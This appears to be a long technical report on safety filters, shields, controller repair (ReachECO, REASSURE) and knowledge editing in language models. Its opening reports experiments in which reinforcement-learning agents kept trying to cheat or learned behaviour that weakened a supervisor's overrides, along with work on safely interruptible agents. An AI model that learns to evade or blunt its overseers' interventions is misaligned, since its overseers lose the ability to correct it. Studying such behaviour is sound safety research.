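In the first task, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to cheat and the supervisor kept stopping them. The other two algorithms learned behaviour that reduced the effect of the supervision. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest rewards may be preferable, because their failed attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

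The whisky task shows the drawback of an agent that doesn't account for a supervisor's overrides, because such an agent also doesn't account for damage to its own control. These environments have few states, so the results are better evidence for the theory than for how a large network would behave.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had proved an earlier version of the result. They were concerned that an agent expecting reward might learn to avoid interruptions, according to *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. They proved that Q-learning already lacks this tendency and that a small change removes it from Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the policy. They also show that virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is *on-policy*. This corrects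 researchers' suspicion that Q-learning ignores overrides because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from the actions of another.

The effect of an override also depends on which action the algorithm records. If it records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override. If it records the policy's proposal together with what happened next, the override becomes part of the environment and Q-learning adapts to it. The robot at the corner would then learn that proposing a direct crossing at A leads to a 13-minute journey. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) similarly distinguishes safeguards that belong to the environment from those that belong to the policy. With a safeguard in the environment, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, while a policy with a built-in safeguard gives them zero probability.

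Recording the wrong actions can ruin training. In Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking task, agents trained with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, docked in 85% of attempts when they recorded their own proposed actions. When they recorded the override's corrected actions instead, they never docked, even with the override on.

### Can safety and performance be learned separately?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* treats the filter as part of the environment and proves that a *perfect* filter need not reduce performance. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the largest region where it can avoid failure forever, like the winning region of a shield.

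If $\phi(s,a)$ is the filter's output, then for any estimate $V$ of future reward,

$$\max_{a}\left[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right] = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right]$$

On the left, the agent can propose any action but only safe ones get through, while on the right it chooses directly among the safe actions. Since the agent on the left can get any safe action by proposing it, both sides have the same options and the same best achievable return. A policy that is nearly optimal in the filtered environment is therefore nearly optimal among all safe policies, as long as it keeps the same filter.

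The proof also assumes that training starts in the safe region, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The learning algorithm must converge, which usually requires enough exploration. The algorithm must also learn with the filter on, so the theorem doesn't apply to a frozen policy.

The experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. One learned filter simulated a fallback policy taking over after the proposed action, and allowed the action only if the car could almost stop within 100 steps. With this filter, no violations occurred in any of the five training runs per task. A second filter, which relied on a network's prediction of danger, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the unfiltered comparison methods. Returns with both filters matched or exceeded those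 of the comparison methods.

These results fit the theorem, but neither filter was provably perfect. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the second filter and kept the best one.

The earlier drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used much the same method, but also penalized the policy for the filter's corrections. All results below were measured with the filter on.

| Training | Return, of 250 | Rate of change of commands |
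|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 16.4 |
| No filter, moderate penalty for violations | 210 | 4.7 |
| Filter, light penalty for corrections | 213 | 9.4 |
| Filter, medium penalty for corrections | 214 | 7.5 |
| Filter, heavy penalty for corrections | 211 | 3.8 |

Training with the filter gave the highest return, as the theorem would suggest, but training without it and penalizing violations gave most of the same gain over the first row. A finished policy can thus work quite well with a new filter if it has already learned to stay within similar limits. Results on a real drone were similar. Out of 375 points, the policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 264, one trained with a large penalty for violations scored 312, and the best filter-trained policy scored 316.

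The last three rows also show that the amount of chattering can differ widely even when returns are nearly equal. The theorem doesn't limit how often the filter intervenes. If the filter replaces an unsafe proposal with the best safe action, the agent loses no reward by continuing to make that proposal. Developers who want smooth movement have to include it in the reward.

### Does this answer the worry about displacement?

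The theorem covers a policy that is nearly optimal from *every* state in the safe region, including those where a filter has just corrected it, so a correction can't expose a state where the policy is badly trained. A real network meets this condition only if training reaches those states often enough.

But a filter, like a shield, doesn't prevent harms that nobody specified. If the robot's reward counts only minutes, the 12-minute street is the best choice, however often the robot frightens pedestrians there. The guarantee also no longer applies directly once developers change the filter, because each override a company adds after an incident gives the policy a new environment.

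### The same override on a frozen and a learning policy

Over 10,000 journeys, the detour at A sends 2,000 robots through the unfamiliar side street B, where the frozen policy fails 160 times in the milder case. It will fail about as often over the next 10,000. A learning policy can improve from those journeys if its algorithm trains on what happens in B.

Phan and colleagues trained a rover's policy using data from its overrides. Whenever the backup was in control, the program computed the action the policy would have taken, simulated it for one step and penalized the policy if it was unsafe. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 journeys, which produced about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested each version of the policy without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points.

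| Training updates | Would have triggered the backup | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

After 20,000 updates, 21 fewer runs triggered the backup, but 14 more ran out of time, so some of the failures had shifted from backup triggers to timeouts. Both became less common with further training. Three million extra samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, perhaps because few of those samples came from the states where the policy had trouble. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the improvement may not carry over fully to a new course.

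A learning policy can also move failures in a way that a frozen one can't. A frozen policy still heads for A at the earlier corner, but if learning takes the override into account, all 2,000 robots may use the 12-minute street instead. If 9% of them fail there, that makes 180 failures, compared with 160 for the frozen policy, even though nobody has patched anything on that street.

A frozen policy and one that keeps learning behave alike if the override almost never triggers, since it then barely changes the journeys or the training data. They can also stay close if the learning algorithm ignores overrides and the policy was already optimal without them. Otherwise, developers need to repeat their tests as learning continues, because the policy may choose a different street a week later. A test of a frozen policy with its override remains valid until the override or the surroundings change.

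## Can a learned controller be repaired without breaking what worked?

Developers can correct a faulty policy from outside with an override, or they can repair the network itself and then freeze it again. Repair is difficult because the faulty outputs share weights with outputs that were already right, so a change that fixes one can break another. Much of the research on repair has used image classifiers, which are easier to repair than controllers.

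### Repairing chosen outputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method finds the smallest change to one layer of weights that guarantees the right output on every input in a list. The main obstacle is that in a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, the weights affect both which neurons are active and what those neurons output. A small change to the weights can therefore switch neurons on or off across many inputs.

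One repair method keeps two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the repair changes only the second copy, which computes the values. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the second copy, so linear programming can find the smallest repair to that layer or prove that none exists.

In their worked example, a tiny network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair must lower the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and raise the second to between −0.2 and 0. If $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ are the changes to three weights, the repaired network $N'$ gives

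$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\,\Delta_2$$

$$N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\,\Delta_2 + 1.5\,\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

To correct the first output, $\Delta_2$ must be at least 0.6. On its own, this change would push the second output from −1 to −1.9, further from its target. The smallest repair therefore also sets $\Delta_3$ to about 1.13, which brings the second output to −0.2. Both listed inputs now produce correct outputs, but the repair has also changed the outputs for nearby inputs, which the list does not constrain.

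The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once, such as every image on the line between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. A ReLU network's output along such a line is made up of straight pieces, so correcting the ends of each piece corrects everything between them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measure *efficacy*, the share of inputs used in the repair that the network now gets right; *drawdown*, the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs; and *generalization*, here the accuracy gained on similar inputs that the repair did not use. The table compares their method with fine-tuning all the weights on the same repair examples. Figures are in percentage points.

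| Task | Method | Generalization | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 752 misleading photographs | Provable repair | – | 5.3 |
| | Fine-tuning, better of two settings | – | 13.4 |
| Foggy handwritten digits | Provable repair, second layer | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| | Provable repair, last layer | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| | Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| | Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 60.0 | 3.2 |
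| Aircraft collision avoidance | Provable repair | 94.7 | 0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 96.0 | 11.9 |

The provable repairs in the table all had 100% efficacy, but efficacy doesn't measure how well a repair works on similar inputs. After the last-layer repair, the network still misread about a third of new foggy digits. In the aircraft task, 290 of 5,466 similar violations of the safety rule remained after the provable repair. Fine-tuning left only 216, but it also made 650 of 5,466 previously correct decisions wrong.

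Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the low drawdown to making the smallest possible change. The photograph and aircraft results fit this explanation, but the digit results are less clear. On the digits, fine-tuning with the lower learning rate beat the last-layer repair on both measures, although it gave no guarantee for images between its training samples. Fine-tuning was also unpredictable, since the higher learning rate led to 31 points of drawdown.

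A small change to a network's weights can still change its behaviour a lot. In *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore choose a repair that also keeps the network's error on its original task low. This addresses drawdown more directly than limiting the weight change, but it requires samples from the original training domain, which developers may no longer have.

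REASSURE, a method by Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li, keeps the original weights and adds a small network for each faulty region. Kresse and colleagues describe these patches as acting locally around the faulty regions. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so such a correction has to fade out over a thin border instead of stopping exactly at the region's edge.

### Why correct single outputs are not enough

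Unlike an image classifier's answer, a controller's action can only be judged by what happens afterward. In the earlier example, with the car 24 metres from the van, no repaired output could have prevented the crash.

*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) repairs a controller at one known bad state, from which its next step would be unsafe. The controller is a neural network designed so that each of its linear pieces has its own weights. The repair changes the piece responsible for the failure, under constraints that keep a separate, already verified set of starting states safe. For the bad state, the guarantee covers only the next step, so the repaired controller could still reach an unsafe state in two steps.

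The usual alternative is to retrain the controller, verify it and repeat. Santa Cruz and colleagues warn that this can fail to make progress, with each round of training achieving one safety property by undoing another.

Repairing one step at a time is enough if developers already know the losing set, the states from which failure is unavoidable. Likewise, a shield with access to this set needs to check only one step ahead. But developers rarely know the losing set for a real system.

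### ReachECO, step by step

ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues published in November 2026, searches for repairs several steps ahead and can start without knowing the losing set. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of box-shaped *cells* and take one fixed action in each. The controllers in the experiments learn by gradient descent, like other networks, but convert exactly into digital circuits. The procedure has six parts:

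1. *Forward reachability.* The program begins with a whole region of starting states, divided into boxes. For each box, it applies the controller's action and calculates a larger box that contains every state the system could reach by the next step. It also checks the states the system passes through on the way.
2. *Failing regions.* A box fails if the controller's action could lead to an unsafe state or into the part of the losing set found so far.
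3. *Search for a safe continuation.* The program tries other actions for each failing box. When it looks several steps ahead, every box that an action could lead to must also have a safe action, and so on to the end of the search.
4. *Backtracking.* If no action works, the program returns to the box one step earlier and searches one step further ahead. If it proves that every action from a box leads into the losing set, it adds the box to that set, which shortens later searches.
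5. *Conflicts between repairs.* Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, which can have only one. A constraint solver looks for a choice of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If there is none, the program backtracks further.
6. *Recheck.* A repaired controller may visit new states, so the program repeats the forward calculation from the earliest step that the repair could have affected.

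The program stops when it has covered a chosen number of steps without a failure. If the set of reachable states stops growing before then, the controller is safe for all time. The final patch is

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original controller and the sum runs over the repaired cells. The function $g_q(x)$ is 1 if state $x$ lies in cell $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells the controller's output stays exactly the same.

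The recheck catches failures that a repair has moved elsewhere. If a first repair made the car from the earlier example swerve around the cyclist, the next forward calculation would show the car hitting the barrier. The program would then search backwards for an earlier action that avoids both.

Kresse and colleagues prove that, under the model, any controller the program returns avoids the specified failure from every starting state. The program can also return "unknown". They prove that if it tries every action, it will find a repair whenever one exists within its approximations. But they call such a search largely aspirational because there can be too many actions to try.

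### What the repairs changed

The first test was a simulated cruise control task in which the car must not hit the one in front. Kresse and colleagues compared several methods, some of which were given the losing set in advance. In the table, "changed" is the share of all states in which the controller's output changed at all. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the average change is on the same scale.

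| Method | Type of controller | Knew the losing set? | Changed | Average change | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Cells | Yes | 8.2% | 0.036 | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Cells | Yes | 96.9% | 0.324 | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | ReLU | Yes | 47.8% | 0.036 | Yes |
| REASSURE | ReLU | Yes | 1.2% | 0.003 | No |
| ReachECO | Cells | No | 12.6% | 0.057 | Yes |
| STLGym | ReLU | No | 41.4% | 0.151 | No |

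The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods repaired the same five controllers. Fine-tuning also made them safe, but it changed the output almost everywhere, even though its training data included 100,000 of the original controller's safe decisions. Its average change was nine times as large as ReachECO's.

REASSURE made the smallest changes, partly because it started from a better controller. That controller crashed in 12.7% of test runs, compared with an average of 24.6% for the five cell-based ones. The patched network has no safety proof because the verification program couldn't handle its design.

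After ReachECO's repair, none of the five controllers crashed in 1,000 test runs each, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The gain seems to come almost entirely from the avoided crashes. For all five controllers, the figures are consistent with safe runs scoring roughly 3,900 points both before and after the repair, and crashed runs scoring about −1,930. The repair apparently changed little in the runs that already worked.

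STLGym fine-tunes a controller with a reward for staying far from a violation. Kresse and colleagues ran it five times for another 200,000 steps, as many as the original training. Reward fell sharply in some runs, and none of the resulting controllers reached 100% safety in tests. These runs started from a ReLU controller, and the tests began close to the losing set, where mistakes are hardest to correct. This is evidence that more training doesn't reliably remove the last failures, but it isn't a direct comparison with the controllers ReachECO repaired.

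The second test was a spacecraft docking task that took more than 850 steps. ReachECO produced a safety proof for all three controllers. One needed no changes, another needed changes in five cells, and the third, which had failed in 24% of test runs from the chosen starting region, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total. Average reward did not fall for any of them.

The proofs cover only the chosen starting region. The controller that needed no repair still failed in 4.4% of runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock, and most of that circle lies outside the region.

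### A repair without an observed failure

In the third test, Car2D, a simulated car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 sampled runs without a failure, but the forward calculation found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. The sampled runs had almost never entered some of the repaired cells.

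Kresse and colleagues offer two explanations. The failure may be real but so rare that the test runs missed it. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Or the failure may not exist. The program encloses the reachable states in boxes that are slightly too large, so a box can touch an obstacle that no real path would hit.

The experiment doesn't determine which explanation is right. If the second is right, the repair prevented no failures and changed some actions that were already safe. Developers may still accept this in exchange for a proof, but they shouldn't count all 39 changes as bug fixes.

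### Protecting what already works

Ordinary neural networks have no separate cells, so a change to their weights can affect their behavior in any state. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that tests each change against cases that already worked. It divides the starting states into small regions and uses a verification program to find and protect those from which the controller always succeeds. It then makes small random changes to the weights to improve the failing regions, discarding a change if even one of 100 sampled starting states in any protected region now leads to failure. At the end, the verification program checks every region again.

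They tested this on an underwater vehicle that has to stay within a certain distance of a pipe, and on a car that has to climb out of a valley.

| Task | Method | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | With protection | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 |
| | Without protection | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 |
| Mountain car | With protection | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |
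| | Without protection | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |

In the first task, protecting the regions that already worked didn't reduce the share of failing regions repaired, but in the second it reduced that share from 36.1% to 23.5%. A more conventional method, which follows the gradient towards better performance, repaired no regions in either task because it couldn't find a step that improved the failing regions without breaking a protected one.

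"Repaired" here means 100 sampled runs succeeded, which is weaker than a proof. "Lost" means the verification program could no longer prove a region safe. In the underwater task, the published counts imply that none of the sampled runs from the nine lost regions failed.

In the mountain-car task, the repair also caused new failures. The method neither protected nor tried to repair 11 regions, because the program couldn't verify them and the samples showed no failure. Repairing 123 of the 523 failing regions should have left 400, but 410 failed afterwards. Since every verified region passed again, the ten extra failures must have come from those 11 regions.

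### Small edits based on one run

A repair can also go wrong because it is based on unrepresentative evidence. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (May 2026), Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito had a language model improve very small policies by editing their parameters. In one version, each policy ran 20 times, and the model read a record of one run before proposing a change. The researchers then tested the edited policy.

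Of 1,000 edits per game, 34% made the policy worse in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and 31.6% did so in a simple version of Pong. An edit that suited the observed run often disrupted behaviour that had worked in the other 19 runs. The most common problem was that the model revised policies already nearly perfect. Abu Hara and colleagues attribute fewer than 1% of the cases to chance alone.

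Showing the model the best, worst and median runs instead didn't solve the problem. In CartPole, 30.4% of edits still made the policy worse. In about three quarters of those cases, the model's reasoning cited a worst run that was not typical of the policy. Developers who patch a robot after an accident have similar evidence, because an accident report describes one of the robot's worst runs.

The best version gave the model a typical run, statistics from all 20 runs and an instruction to leave strong policies alone. The share of harmful edits fell to 13.7% in CartPole and 12.4% in Pong. Even so, one edit cut a CartPole policy's average score from 436 out of 500 to 173. The policy had succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, and the model tried to fix the occasional failures by changing one parameter from −0.5 to −0.3 and another from −1.8 to −1.5.

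CartPole's policy was linear, so each parameter affects the action in almost every state, and even a small edit can change its behavior in many states. As a final safeguard, the researchers ran the edited policy another 20 times and kept the old one if it had scored higher. This caught the drop to 173, but a test of average reward would still accept an edit that fixes five runs and breaks three.

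### Where provable repair reaches its limits

The state in these experiments has few dimensions. Kresse and colleagues' cruise control uses two numbers, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. Dividing each into 82 intervals gives about 6,700 cells. The docking task uses four numbers with 162 intervals each, which gives about 690 million cells, and six numbers would give 18 trillion. The program doesn't have to visit every cell, but it must follow all the states the system could reach. A delivery robot's camera image has far more dimensions than the state in any of these tasks.

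Looking far ahead also takes a lot of computation. To cover the full range of distances in the cruise-control task without knowing the losing set, the program had to search 11 or more steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, 11 steps allow up to 285 billion sequences, so Kresse and colleagues let the program try only full braking. Verification can be slow even without such a search. In Lu and colleagues' mountain-car task, it took an average of 33 minutes per region, or about 490 hours of processor time to check all 900 regions once.

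The proofs also depend on a model of how the system moves. In the cruise-control model, the car in front never changes speed, so the proof doesn't apply if it brakes suddenly. The model also lets the following car brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, more than ten times as hard as the car in the earlier example. As with a shield, a model broad enough to cover anything pedestrians might do could leave no safe action.

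ReachECO's exact patches require a controller with a finite number of cells. Developers whose robot already runs on an ordinary network would first have to train a new controller of this type, which removes much of the reason for patching.

Finally, a poor policy may need many patches. The patch for the docking controller with 3,309 repaired cells changed only a tiny share of the controller's behaviour, but it added about 6,400 small lookup tables, roughly three times the 2,000 or so in the controller's learned layers.

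## How far do weight edits to language models spread?

In a language model, the weights behind a wrong answer about France also help produce answers about Spain, cooking and Python code, so developers can't correct each answer through its own separate set of weights. Since 2022, researchers have nonetheless built methods that change single facts in a trained model. The best known include ROME and MEMIT, which edit the weights, and GRACE, which leaves them unchanged.

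### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats part of one layer as a store of keys and values. As the model reads "The capital of France is", the activity entering this part of the layer serves as the key. The output is the value, which later layers turn into "Paris". Suppose developers want the answer to be "Lyon". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, set out the usual procedure:

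1. *Choose a layer.* ROME uses causal tracing, which looks for the layers that matter most to the model's answer.
2. *Record the key.* The key $k$ is the activity in that layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject, here "France".
3. *Find a new value.* The weights $W$ currently turn $k$ into $kW$. An optimizer searches for the correction $r$ that makes "Lyon" as likely as possible when added to this output.
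4. *Write it into the weights.* ROME calculates a change $\Delta W$ that turns the output for $k$ into $kW + r$ and disturbs the outputs for other text as little as possible.

The evidence for the first step of "locate-then-edit" methods is weaker than their name suggests. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) edited layers chosen in earlier studies, citing a finding that causal tracing results do not correlate with editing success.

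The fourth step contains the protection for everything else. As we saw earlier, the smallest possible change to the weights spills over onto every input that overlaps with $k$. ROME instead uses

$$\Delta W = \frac{C^{-1}k^{\top} r}{k\,C^{-1}k^{\top}}$$

where $C$ is the average of $x^{\top}x$ over inputs $x$ from a sample of ordinary text. Of all the changes that produce the correction, this one has the smallest average squared effect on that sample.

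A toy example shows how this protection can increase an edit's effect on other inputs. Suppose the layer's input has two uncorrelated features, one active for any country and one only for text about France, so that the key for France is $(1, 1)$. In ordinary text, the average square of the country feature is 100 times that of the French one. The smallest edit would apply 50% of the correction to an input with only the country feature, such as a question about Spain, and 50% to an input with only the French feature, such as a question about Camembert. ROME's formula cuts the effect on the Spain question to 1% but raises the effect on the Camembert question to 99%.

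The protection has moved the side effect from a common input to a rare one. A real layer has thousands of features, so the split is usually less stark. But the average still favours whatever is frequent in the sample, much as ordinary training favours the states a policy visits most.

### Many facts at once, or none in the weights

MEMIT writes many facts in one batch and spreads the change over several layers. It doesn't require an exact match for each fact and looks for the best compromise instead. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, give the standard objective for repeated edits of this kind:

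$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|K_1\Delta - E\|^2 + \|K_p\Delta\|^2 + \|K_0\Delta\|^2$$

The rows of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and $E$ contains their corrections. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and $K_0$ holds keys from a sample of ordinary text. The formula does not protect inputs that resemble none of these.

GRACE works like a runtime override inside the network. It stores each edit in a codebook as a key, taken from the model's internal activity, and a replacement value. At one chosen layer, it compares the current activity with the stored keys. If a key is close enough, its value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the original model runs unchanged. The old answer stays in the weights, so this is a masked failure in the sense used earlier, and the answer returns when a question's activity isn't close enough to a stored key.

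### Does the edit reach far enough, and no further?

The tests for edits closely match those for efficacy, generalization and drawdown in network repair. *Reliability* measures whether the model gives the new answers to the edited questions. *Generalization* usually measures whether it also does so when the questions are rephrased. *Portability*, a harder test, covers consequences of the edit, such as which river flows through the French capital after an edit changes which city that is. *Locality*, or specificity, measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

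In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied all of these tests to a small model that reasons step by step before answering. The table includes AlphaEdit, a later method related to MEMIT that adds protection for existing knowledge, and SCR, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The figures are percentages.

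| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased | Consequences | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 36 | 42 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| ROME, successive edits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, successive edits | 46 | 35 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| GRACE, successive edits | 38 | 3 | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| SCR, successive edits | 90 | 90 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

The unedited model scores only 15.5% on questions unrelated to the edit, apparently because Ren and colleagues graded its answers against reference answers. A model edited without side effects would therefore also score about 15.5%.

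GRACE did not harm unrelated answers, but it did no better than the unedited model on rephrased questions. After a single edit, ROME carried the change over to rephrased questions and some of its consequences, but damaged most of the unrelated answers. SCR was the best on every test, though it missed more than half of the consequences. It also makes the model slower, since the program has to search the stored facts and the model has to read a longer prompt.

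### Successive edits to code models

Chhetri and colleagues tested edits to models that write code, where a wrong result is easy to detect. Programming libraries change, and a model trained on an old version keeps writing code for that version. The researchers invented changes to 140 Python functions, so that no model could have encountered them in training. For example, they renamed `tuple` to `create_tuple` and made `max` return an item's position as well as its value. They edited three code models of about 7 billion parameters each, then ran the programs the models wrote for new problems. A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests.

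The table shows the share of problems solved, as a range across the three models. Before editing, all three scored 1.00 on both kinds of problem. "Limited fine-tuning" retrains one part of one layer and caps the size of the change.

| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Changed functions, successive edits | Unchanged functions, one edit | Unchanged functions, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
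| GRACE | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.81–0.95 |
| A-GRACE | 0.62–0.66 | 0.02–0.61 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.00–0.95 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 0.63–0.68 | 0.26–0.42 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.33–0.40 |
| ROME | 0.26–0.55 | 0.00 | 0.36–0.75 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.23–0.58 | 0.00 | 0.28–0.81 | 0.00 |

Two other weight-editing methods also fell to zero. The last two columns are the clearest evidence of spreading, because those problems are unrelated to the edits. After a single MEMIT edit, one model could no longer solve 72% of these problems. After successive edits, several models produced gibberish. One repeatedly output the Python keyword `def`, which Python accepts as a valid name, so this model would have scored perfectly on a check of whether its programs compiled.

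ROME was designed for one correction at a time. MEMIT can handle large batches of edits, but it becomes unstable when developers apply edits one after another.

For changed functions, the starting score of 1.00 presumably measures performance with the old versions, since the unedited models had no way of knowing the invented ones. A fall from 1.00 to 0.65 therefore combines damage from the edit with failure to learn the change. The unedited model's score on the invented functions would be a fairer baseline.

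This matters most for GRACE, whose 0.52 to 0.58 looks like a success. In a separate analysis of single edits, Chhetri and colleagues kept only problems where the unedited model had used the function in question. With GRACE, models solved 38% to 48% of these problems but used the changed function correctly in only 13% to 19%. The other solutions avoided the function. No method solved more than two of ten problems that required it. GRACE kept the models working, but there is much less evidence that it taught them the new functions.

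An edit can harm a model's performance elsewhere even if it leaves the weights alone. A-GRACE adds a small trained network to GRACE so that stored edits match a wider range of inputs. This worked well on one model but destroyed performance on unrelated problems on the other two, probably because the stored edits began to trigger on inputs they had nothing to do with.

### Why would a small edit do so much damage?

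Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A layer's output is a list of thousands of numbers, and across ordinary text it varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let $\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$ be the typical size of the output in direction $j$, measured over $n$ samples. If an edit shifts the output by $c_j$ in that direction, the relative change is

$$R_j = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

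A shift that is too small to matter in a strong direction can be large in a weak one. In the 30th layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the typical size is about 16 in the strongest direction and 0.00000012 in the weakest. A shift of one millionth would be negligible in the strongest direction but about eight times the typical size in the weakest. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in their training.

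So far this explanation is little more than a definition. It depends on whether large relative distortions go together with damage, and they may not. A direction with almost no activation in ordinary text may also have no effect on later layers, in which case even a huge relative change along it would do no harm.

Across different numbers of edits, reliability tended to fall as distortion rose, with a rank correlation of −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT. But distortion and damage both grow as edits accumulate, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Changes in the strongest directions are better evidence of a link. On a scale where 1 means unchanged and 0 means unrelated to the original, the ten strongest directions in layer 30 scored 0.97 after ten ROME edits and 0.27 after 20. With AlphaEdit, they still scored 0.97 after 1,000 edits. Models collapse under successive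 ROME edits but keep working under AlphaEdit, so this measure correctly distinguishes the two methods.

In a similar comparison, the relative change $R_j$ also failed to predict which method would collapse. After one edit to the same model, AlphaEdit had changed more than 99.9% of directions by more than their normal size, compared with fewer than 1% for MEND, which trains a second network to propose weight changes. Yet only MEND collapsed under successive edits. MEND's distortion may grow faster as edits accumulate, but Ren and colleagues left MEND out of the correlations because it failed too quickly.

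Some of the measurements also look odd. In Llama-2-13B, four quite different editing methods changed the output of layer 30 by an average of 9.36 or 9.37, but changed layer 35 by only 0.02 to 0.12. The close agreement at layer 30 suggests that the measurement there partly reflects something other than the edits.

Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. It plausibly explains how ROME wrecks a model, but developers couldn't use it to predict which method will fail. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit may escape the pattern because it steers changes away from directions that carry existing knowledge. Yang and colleagues tested that mechanism by switching it off, and the results barely changed. The results depended instead on a separate penalty that keeps each weight change small. The edited model failed when the penalty was very weak and largely recovered when it was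 stronger. Much of the damage may therefore come from changes that are too large.

### Edits that last longer

FisherEdit, the method that Yang and colleagues developed from this finding, penalizes changes to some weights more than others. The penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change to one weight and $F_{ij}$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. The researchers estimated $F$ from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to 99.9% of edited questions and 90.9% of rephrased ones. Its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed between the 200th edit and the 1,000th, and six tests of skills such as coding and following instructions remained stable. On questions about neighbouring facts it scored 75.7%. With an equal penalty on every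 weight, this fell only to 72.2%, so most of the protection comes from keeping changes small.

Liu and colleagues developed ManiEdit for edits that involve longer texts, such as a paragraph about a person. It limits each edit's average effect on ordinary text, as ROME does, and also steers new edits away from the keys of earlier ones. After 500 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on four of six general tests was no more than about one percentage point below the original. With two competing methods, accuracy on those tests had fallen to almost zero after 100 edits.

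Collapse under hundreds of edits is therefore avoidable, but the results support the claim of "little loss" less well. ManiEdit's accuracy fell on the other two tests, from 70.4% to 64.9% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 77.4% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so it is probably the best guide to general knowledge among the six. Its net loss of 5.5 points can also hide a larger number of newly broken answers, as the net figure did with the robot arms.

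Side effects are most likely in neighbouring facts, as the Camembert example suggests. Liu and colleagues' general tests cover broad skills, and their detailed questions are about the edited texts, so neither would detect this damage. Yang and colleagues did test for it, using Ripple, a benchmark for the knock-on effects of edits. FisherEdit scored only 42.3% for specificity. Another method, which changed very little and succeeded with just 6.9% of its edits, scored 82.6% with the same model. Much of that 40-point gap is probably damage to facts that should have stayed the same.

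The scoring can also make edits look better than they are. In the neighbouring-facts benchmark where FisherEdit scored 75.7%, the model that MEMIT had broken still scored 48% on edited questions, 48% on rephrasings and 53% on neighbouring facts. Guessing between an old and a new answer would score about the same, so the right baseline may be 50% rather than 0%.

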